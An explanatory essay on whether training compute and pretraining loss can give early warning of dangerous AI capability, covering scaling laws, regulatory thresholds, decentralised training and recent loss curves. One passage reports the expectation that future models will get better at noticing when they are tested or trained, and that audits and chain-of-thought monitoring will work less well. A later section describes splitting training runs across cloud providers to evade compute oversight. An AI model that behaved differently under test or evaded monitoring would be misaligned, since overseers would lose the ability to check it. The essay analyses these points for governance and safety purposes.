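# Training compute as a predictor of when dangerous AI capability arrives

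## What training compute is and how it could give warning

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Most of these are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Large training runs now take more than 10^25 FLOP, and for most of the past decade models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Developers have to plan and pay for a run before it starts, so the figure is available before anyone can test the finished model. For this reason, people who worry that some future model could do severe harm, by helping to make a biological weapon or by attacking critical computer systems, have looked to compute for early warning. The European Union's AI Act and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, both used a FLOP figure to single out models for extra scrutiny,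 and some AI companies have tied their own safety tests to growth in compute. How much warning the figure gives depends on what it counts and on how many inferences are needed to predict harm from it.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them bit by bit as the model processes text. The text comes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. To predict the next token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, added the two together: 2 operations per parameter going forward and 4 going back, or 6 for each parameter and each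 token. For N parameters and D tokens of training text, the compute C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For example, Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same total.

Someone who knows the hardware can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed the Llama run would keep 20,000 such chips busy for ten weeks, and longer in practice, since chips seldom reach their rated speed. Epoch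 AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute of leading training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Faster chips account for a factor of about 1.4, more chips for 1.7 and longer runs for 1.5.

Many models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token, so the formula should count only the active ones. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion for the model Trinity Large. With 17 trillion training tokens, this gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider who knew only the total parameter count would estimate 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times too high.

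The formula also covers only the first stage of training, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and so picks up the structure of language and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Everything after that is post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and it can sharply improve coding and reasoning. For years it added very little to total training compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of.

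That changed in late 2024, when developers found ways to use far more compute productively in reinforcement learning. This produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the new methods let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. Epoch judged that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less total compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, and expected post-training to soon make up a large share of training compute.

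Definitions of training compute differ in what they include. A recital of the EU's AI Act counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, arguing that the known regularities concern pretraining, that outside developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and that the extra compute is small. The last reason has weakened since they wrote. There is also no agreement on whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training text.

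### Scaling laws

Compute interests forecasters because its effect on pretraining is regular. Researchers score a model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and they have found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. The simple form of this scaling law, in the notation of Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, is

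L(C) = E + λ × C^(−η)

Here L is the loss and C the compute. E is the lowest possible loss, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect predictor would make errors. The constants λ and η come from experiments. Every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between L and E by the same proportion, so each further reduction of that proportion takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

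Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, established the regularity in 2020 for transformers, the design that nearly all language models share. In their formula, loss fell as a power of model size, of data and of compute, with no floor above zero. Some of the trends held across a more than ten-million-fold range. For compute the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. They also concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it to train a bigger model and only a little to train on more text.

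Others followed that advice for two years, until Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the 2020 team's use of losses measured partway through long runs. The settings of those runs suited their full length, which made training on less text look worse than it was. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks and beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, an exam-style test of academic knowledge.

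The equal split has held up better than the fitted constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questioned both the constants and their confidence intervals. As a rule of thumb, the split works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now deliberately train small models on far more tokens than this because small models are cheap to run afterwards, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. An extreme case, from the figures in *UberWeb*, is Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter. Its training compute, 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, is within a factor of two of Chinchilla's, though Chinchilla has about forty times as many parameters.

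### Loss, effective compute and the capabilities index

Debates about compute also refer to pretraining loss and perplexity. Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next, measured on text kept out of training. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, and here it would be 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as the training of a compressor, since whoever can predict a text well can also store it in less space. OpenAI's published record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out portion of its own code, as Cotra and Denain (2026) explain for the evaluation group METR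 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Losses are comparable only on the same text and the same tokens. Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, though he calls it a good research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. Jared Kaplan co-led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer at Anthropic.

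Effective compute is the FLOP count adjusted for improvements in training methods. If training has become three times as efficient since some reference date, a run of 10^25 FLOP today counts as 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models capability as k × log F + b, where F is the FLOP count, k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. When algorithmic progress raises b by Δb, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k), so multiplying real FLOP by that factor gives effective FLOP. Heim and Koessler rank effective compute as a better guide to risk than the raw count, but much harder to measure. Measuring it is hard because b for a new recipe can be worked out only from the capability score of a model already trained with it.

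The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, supplies such a score. Strong models soon get nearly everything right on any single benchmark, so Epoch fits many benchmarks together. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected result follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score about 50%. The version that Ho and colleagues published used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI has since set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The index inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including that developers can train towards them. A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has units of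 constant size, as degrees Celsius do, so a ten-point rise at one end of a scale may not represent the same improvement as a ten-point rise at the other.

### From operations to danger

Heim and Koessler describe compute as imperfectly correlated with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Using compute to warn of a particular danger depends on four links, any of which can fail even if the others hold. Compute has to predict loss. Loss has to predict general capability, of the kind the ECI tracks. General capability has to predict a specific dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. And someone has to know how that ability compares with the dangerous-capability threshold, the level at which a model could cause or enable severe harm.

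Training compute predicts a model's loss well as long as the training recipe stays the same. Gadre and colleagues fitted a scaling law to small models and then predicted the loss of a run that used 300 times as much compute. Such predictions become less accurate when the recipe changes, as it did between Gopher and Chinchilla, which nominally differed only in how DeepMind divided the compute budget between model size and training data.

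There is also good evidence, within limits, that a model's loss predicts its general capability. The same team predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using experiments that took a twentieth of its training compute. But the relation held among models trained on the same data, before any post-training. It does not cover GPT-5, because OpenAI put much of the effort into post-training, which pretraining loss does not measure.

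The link from general capability to a specific ability is weaker. Gadre and colleagues could predict average performance across their tasks but found single tasks difficult to predict. Ho and colleagues saw similar unevenness in finished models, with several of Anthropic's Claude models doing better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores implied, and worse on one that relied on images. Epoch keeps a separate index for cyber ability, which includes tests that the general index leaves out. Timing is also hard to predict. Loss can improve smoothly while success on a task jumps, or seems to jump because the test gives credit only for a fully correct answer. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as loss continues to fall, and adds, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

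Even a perfect measurement of the ability would not show the threshold at which it becomes dangerous. Heim and Koessler say this threshold depends on how many people want to do harm and how able they are, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. All of these can change while the model stays the same. For example, a given skill at exploiting software flaws is less useful to an attacker once hospitals and utilities have patched their systems.

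Modest errors add up along such a chain. Suppose each link were a straight-line relation with a correlation of 0.9, which would be excellent by the standards of most social forecasting, and the errors were unrelated. Over four links, the correlation between compute and danger would be 0.9^4, or about 0.66. The 0.9 is invented, but this multiplication is how a person can accept the scaling laws in full and still doubt that compute gives reliable warning of danger.

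### What the warning is for, and when it comes

How much these errors matter depends on what compute is used to predict. The hardest thing to predict is the first crossing, the first time any model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold. That prediction requires all four links to hold beyond the range of every existing model, and there is no earlier case to check it against.

Once one developer has reached a dangerous capability with a known method and amount of compute, the task is to track how the capability spreads as others become able to afford the same run. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices, and cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that pace, the same run would cost $35 million two years later. Better methods or distillation, which trains one model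 on another's outputs, could lower the cost further.

The third use, choosing which models to test, can rely on a much less precise measure, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary evaluation. However, a dangerous model that falls below the threshold still goes untested. Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds mainly for this purpose, as an "initial filter", and would use tests of the model itself to decide which safeguards it needs.

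Training compute is a crude measure, and the reason to use it is that it gives early warning. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a developer often knows its compute budget in advance, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. Small trial runs then let it forecast the model's loss, and the actual loss is known at the end of pretraining. Benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities come later. Each successive signal comes closer to the possible harm and leaves less time to act. A large pretraining run lasts months, so notice at the planning stage lets the developer tighten security before there is a model worth stealing and gives outside testers time to prepare. If the first warning is a test on the finished model, the weights (the trained values of its parameters) are already on the company's servers. But this early notice covers only planned new pretraining runs. Another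 round of reinforcement learning on an existing base model may make it much stronger while leaving its pretraining compute unchanged.

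## The view that compute is the best signal available before training

People who defend compute as a signal mostly agree that it is crude. They argue that every more accurate measure is available later, takes more work to obtain or is easier to fake. Heim and Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI made this case most fully in 2024, when they ranked compute against ten other measures that a regulator might use.

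### Heim and Koessler's six reasons

Heim and Koessler's most important reason, which they say may also be the most controversial, is that risk tends to rise with compute. A larger training run usually produces a more capable model, which can do more harm if misused. People will also use it more widely and rely on it more, so any fault affects more of them. Heim and Koessler admit that more capable models also make fewer mistakes, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

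Compute is also easy to measure, and the unit keeps its meaning, whereas benchmarks quickly go out of date.

Third, compute is hard to game. A company could get under a limit on test scores by training its model to do badly on the test while keeping the ability. Getting under a compute limit requires using less compute, which produces a weaker model unless the company's methods improve. Better methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute. Heim and Koessler count these as ordinary progress, not evasion, but a regulator looking for dangerous models would miss such a model either way. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing models in use, cites four techniques for building a highly capable model below a compute limit: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model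 runs.

Developers know a model's training compute before training begins, so they can plan precautions around it. Outsiders can also check it with much less access than they would need to check a test score. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the model's design or training data.

The last reason is that only rich companies can afford the largest training runs, so a high enough threshold exempts startups and university groups. As chips get cheaper, the threshold will start to cover these smaller groups unless regulators raise it.

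Here is how five of the measures compare in their ranking, which they call a first pass:

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to game | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No |
| Tests of capability | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
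| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Compute has the lowest score of the five signals for tracking risk, but it is the only one that is both easy to measure and known before training.

They therefore argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Crossing a compute threshold should oblige a company to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. It may also justify precautions such as stronger security, provided the company can drop them if they prove unnecessary. The EU's AI Act works in roughly this way. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise. US environmental regulators similarly make a fuller assessment of a contaminant only if its concentration exceeds a set level.

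Heim and Koessler acknowledge several limits of compute, which they call a "very crude proxy" for risk. Specialised biological models need about a hundred times less compute than general ones and depend more on the quality of their data, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers. It is also unclear whether the threshold for general models should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a given capability then takes less compute, but they also put that capability within reach of many small developers, whom a lower threshold would burden.

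They also made two predictions that now look less certain. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, and they thought post-training was unlikely to make a model as capable as one pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. To allow for future gains, they suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower. They wrote before the first reasoning models. GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than the weaker GPT-4.5, is evidence against the prediction about post-training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, gives pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy can fail, because reinforcement learning and the compute spent on running a model now matter more. It instead defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks. That definition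 is closer to capability, but nobody can apply it before a model is trained.

### A cheap first filter

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, were less enthusiastic. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that set its threshold at $100 million of training cost. The report sorts thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer (such as its headcount), the cost of the model (including compute), the model's test results, or its impact (such as its number of users). It recommends that legislators, by default, choose the kind that matches the aim of the law. A law against misuse would then rest on tests of the relevant abilities, with compute as at most a stand-in.

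The group did see practical advantages in compute. A developer who learns only after release that a rule applies cannot go back and handle the training data differently. And the group warned, from New York's experience with an earlier AI rule, that a law may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them. Against this it listed five defects:

- Models that work with different kinds of data, such as text and images, use vastly different amounts of compute.
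- Better algorithms may force regulators to update the line very often.
- The figure does not reflect how people distribute and use a model, and much of the harm depends on that.
- Developers are shifting compute from training a model to running it.
- Distillation and synthetic training data make it complicated to decide what to count.

The group concluded that compute thresholds, if governments use them "at all", may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter and should never be used alone. Public commenters on the draft had disagreed about whether to keep them, but all acknowledged that they have significant flaws. The criticism in the final version was stronger than in the draft.

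Training compute doesn't account for how widely a model is distributed, but this matters less for early warning than for regulation in general. A model that can break into critical systems is dangerous even while it is still on the developer's servers, because someone may steal it. The shift towards running models for longer is a more serious problem, because it adds capability after training compute has been counted.

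### Stopping dangerous models before they exist

With a filter, the developer still trains the dangerous model before testers examine it. Some researchers think this is too late and want governments to cap compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide limit that governments would enforce through restrictions built into chips, a registry of who holds them, and export controls.

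Supporters of a limit on compute prefer it to a limit on measured danger because tests cover only the dangers that people think of. Aviation engineers can quantify risk because they can study past accidents and known kinds of failure. Advanced AI has no such record, and its failures may be impossible to predict. A team worried about biological weapons, for example, writes questions about pathogens. A model could pass that test and still have a dangerous ability that nobody on the team thought of. A ceiling on compute would block any large enough run, whatever the model would have been able to do.

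This is right about tests, but it does not show that compute is the better signal. A compute ceiling protects against unforeseen dangers only if they arise above it, and not knowing what the dangers are makes it hard to set the ceiling, just as it makes it hard to design tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using broad tests of capability to adjust the ceiling over time, with a substantial safety margin. For instance, if a new model matched the previous best with a third of the compute, regulators might cut the ceiling to a third of its level. But they could do so only after somebody had trained the more efficient model.

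Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why governments would want to act before training rather than after. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models fill about one terabyte, and training leaves many copies of them on many chips. No known method lets one state prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build such a system or be modified into one.

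According to Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), MIRI's proposed treaty would have states ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23, and require approval for any training run above 10^22. Llama 3.1 405B used about 38 times the compute at which the ban on training runs begins. Chinchilla, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula given earlier, would have needed approval. Because the ceiling is so far below models that people already use, governments would not have to predict where danger begins. The drawback is that the limits would also stop developers from training harmless and useful models.

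According to Barnett, such a ceiling works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters to train and any model that developers can train below the ceiling remains harmless. Falling compute requirements threaten both conditions. Longer reasoning could also make small models dangerous, though Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest that the effect is limited. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300, about fourteen times as many. Scores also levelled off as models used more tokens. This is some evidence that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could not match one trained with 10^27 by reasoning longer.

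### Training without a large data centre

Developers have needed large clusters mainly because chips have to communicate during training. In the usual method, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, process their own batch of text, and exchange corrections after every batch. These exchanges are so large that the chips have had to be close together and connected by very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years with the same method over home internet connections.

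Researchers have since greatly reduced the traffic between sites. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to 500 batches before the sites combine their changes, and performance drops only slightly. Other methods compress what the sites send, or split the model so that no participant has to hold all of it. The performance loss grows with the number of sites. Using eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster.

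Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways to train a model across multiple locations. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. This does not make a compute ceiling much harder to enforce, since the company and its sites are easy to find. In decentralised training, many participants pool their chips over the internet without a central coordinator, so there may be no single site to inspect and nobody to hold responsible.

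A single developer could use the same techniques to hide a run by renting modest numbers of chips from several cloud companies, so that none of them sees the whole run. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". The run still needs at least as much compute, but splitting it up weakens Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can check the compute figure. Network traffic might reveal the run, but participants in INTELLECT-1, a training run over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to hide a run could synchronise less often.

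So far the pooled runs are small. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models. Pooled runs had grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade. It thought the technical problems could be solved, but that gathering enough chips would be difficult. A pool that matched the peak power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

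Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that they trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The run used 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, whose owners joined and left throughout. It reached 63% of the efficiency of a data-centre setup. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet links on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Both runs are above the level at which MIRI's treaty would require approval, and the larger used about half the amount it would ban.

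Barnett's two conditions therefore conflict. A lower ceiling makes the models beneath it more likely to be harmless, but it also makes a forbidden run easier to carry out undetected. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, shrinking the largest cluster that may go unmonitored, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, all of which mean more surveillance. Decentralised training is a smaller worry for when a dangerous capability first arrives. With a thousandfold gap in compute, a company with large data centres will probably get there first, and decentralised runs would matter more for how quickly others follow.

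### From filtering to warning

Heim and Koessler propose using compute as little more than a filter, which can be useful even if it is wrong about most of the models it selects. In their account, regulators put duties on large models "because they might" pose a high risk.

A warning has to be more specific. Before a run starts, somebody must be able to say that this model may cross a dangerous threshold when earlier ones did not. To base that warning on a FLOP figure, defenders of compute would have to show three things. The first is that models with equal compute have similar abilities, since otherwise the figure cannot separate a dangerous run from a harmless one. The second is that the relation between compute and ability holds steady, or shifts at a known pace, for long enough that a compute threshold based on past models still fits the next one. Barnett cites estimates that the compute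 needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so a compute threshold that was right in January could be 3 to 60 times too high a year later. The third is that the first crossing comes from a larger pretraining run, not from more post-training on an existing model.

Even then, they would need some idea of the level of compute at which systems become dangerous. Barnett, who supports a ceiling, writes that nobody knows what capabilities a system will have before it is trained, and advises governments to act early because clearer signals may come too late. That is a reason to leave a wide margin, but it gives a government no way to tell which of next year's training runs, if any, will be dangerous.

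## The view that pretraining loss should replace raw compute

A compute threshold goes out of date because better methods produce a stronger model from the same amount of compute. Pretraining loss avoids this problem because it measures how well the base model (the model before any further training) predicts text, however much compute went in. If a developer learns to reach the same loss with a third of the compute, the new model may fall below a compute threshold, but it would be on the same side of a loss threshold as the old one.

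After OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026, an employee of the evaluation group METR who posts as Tenobrus argued, in a personal capacity, that loss is a much better thing to track than compute alone because gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. The remark appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase. It is consistent with a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

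The idea predates this debate. In 2022, researchers who compared language models of many sizes found that perplexity predicted behaviour better than model size or training compute. It strongly predicted scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks that the models had to learn from their prompts, regardless of model size. But two years later, developers began putting large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, which can greatly change a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

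### Pachocki's proposal for shared limits

Pachocki starts from the link between prediction and compression. At a loss of 0.90, roughly that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model could compress text to about 1.3 bits per token, and at 0.69 it could compress text to one bit per token. To reach the lower loss, the model has to learn more of the regularities in whatever produced the text. On this view, most other techniques, such as fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, only draw out intelligence the model already gained in pretraining.

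According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, members of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team had similarly said that they could predict a model's test loss in advance, and that a lower loss made the model more intelligent in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is more cautious. He notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, but finds it striking how well it matches people's impressions of real-world performance.

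Pachocki concludes that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression, so perplexity could be a common measure of general intelligence. This measure would remain useful even if AI systems took over much of the research, because it depends only on the resulting model.

Developers would agree on a limit, using perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a second program read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow. Davidmanheim quotes the full passage, in which Pachocki expects the next major capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. In that range, Pachocki also expects today's methods of auditing models to work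 less well, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing or training them. Several OpenAI employees later said that the post was not meant as a specific rule.

Pachocki names four weaknesses of using pretraining loss, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Loss is hard to compare across companies. It is also detached from evaluations that anyone could act on, because a security team cannot tell from a loss of 0.70 whether the model can break into a hospital network. It leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

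Because the lowest possible loss on a text is unknown, it is hard to tell how much a given improvement means. A drop from 0.9 to 0.7 would close two-thirds of the remaining gap if the lowest possible loss were 0.6, but only one-third if it were 0.3.

Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could solve the first problem fairly easily by building a shared test set. They see the second and fourth as problems about when to impose a limit, and they aren't very worried about these because they already want development to slow down. But early warning is mostly a question of when to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss axis. Setting an alarm at a loss of 0.70 therefore requires guessing what happens at that loss, much as setting one at 10^26 FLOP requires guessing what happens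 at that amount of compute.

### The break in OpenAI's record

OpenAI's record covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. The GPT-4.5 team had explained that OpenAI tests on its own code because it knows the code is not on the internet, so no model can do well by remembering it.

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining loss, though they were released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining loss then began to drop with GPT-5.3.

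To measure the change, Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give a factor of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Standard scaling laws predict the opposite, that the decline in loss should slow down if compute grows at a steady rate. Either OpenAI's compute grew much faster than before, its methods improved faster, or the measurement changed.

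The break also matters for forecasting. Starting from a loss of 0.90, reaching 0.70 would have taken about nine years at the old rate and takes about 15 months at the new one. Anyone who extended the old trend at the end of 2025 would have expected Pachocki's window in the mid-2030s. Loss may track capability better than FLOP does, but its earlier trend did not predict the acceleration.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the likeliest explanation is the least exciting one, that OpenAI was catching up. It was widely known that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a new base model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw guesses that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2. That would have left time to fix the pretraining problems,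 apply two years of ordinary human research and start a few larger, partly overlapping runs on compute that OpenAI had not been using. gw does not claim this is certainly true, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, larger training runs caused part of the steep decline, and the decline may slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. A compute threshold could have detected the part caused by larger runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the decline came from compute and how much from better methods. OpenAI published dates instead of FLOP, so outsiders cannot separate the two.

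Another possibility, raised by Mowshowitz, is that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which tends to produce fewer and longer tokens. Each one is harder to predict, so loss per token goes up. An uncorrected switch would hide some of the progress made before 2024, making the early trend look too flat and exaggerating the contrast between the two periods. But it would not explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026, unless OpenAI also changed its tokenizer then.

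Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about catastrophic risk, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. He points out that OpenAI tests on code and that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability rises. OpenAI also admits that the held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve, but allows that it could.

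There is some evidence against Ord's worry. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the loss of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mix. The three measurements agreed closely, and the choice between them made little difference to the results. This makes it less likely that loss on code is misleading in general, though it doesn't rule out a problem with OpenAI's small sample.

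### Anthropic's record

Kaplan replied to OpenAI's post twelve days later by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. The curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and, according to 机器之心, ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

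*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company tests on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

METR compared the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves in an update to its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account, in which some of OpenAI's sudden improvement was delayed progress. It also counts against the idea that the improvement is entirely a quirk of OpenAI's test data, since a second company with different data shows a weaker version of it. However, both companies test on their own code, so an industry-wide shift towards training on code would bend both curves in the way that worries Ord.

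### What loss leaves out

Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, and his figures show how much that can matter. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, according to the table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but Anthropic scores them at 127 and 142.5. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

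Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on pretraining loss would miss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov adjusted each base model's loss for differences in tokenisation, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's ECI score from that loss and its release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, the score rises by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. So about 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued with loss held fixed.

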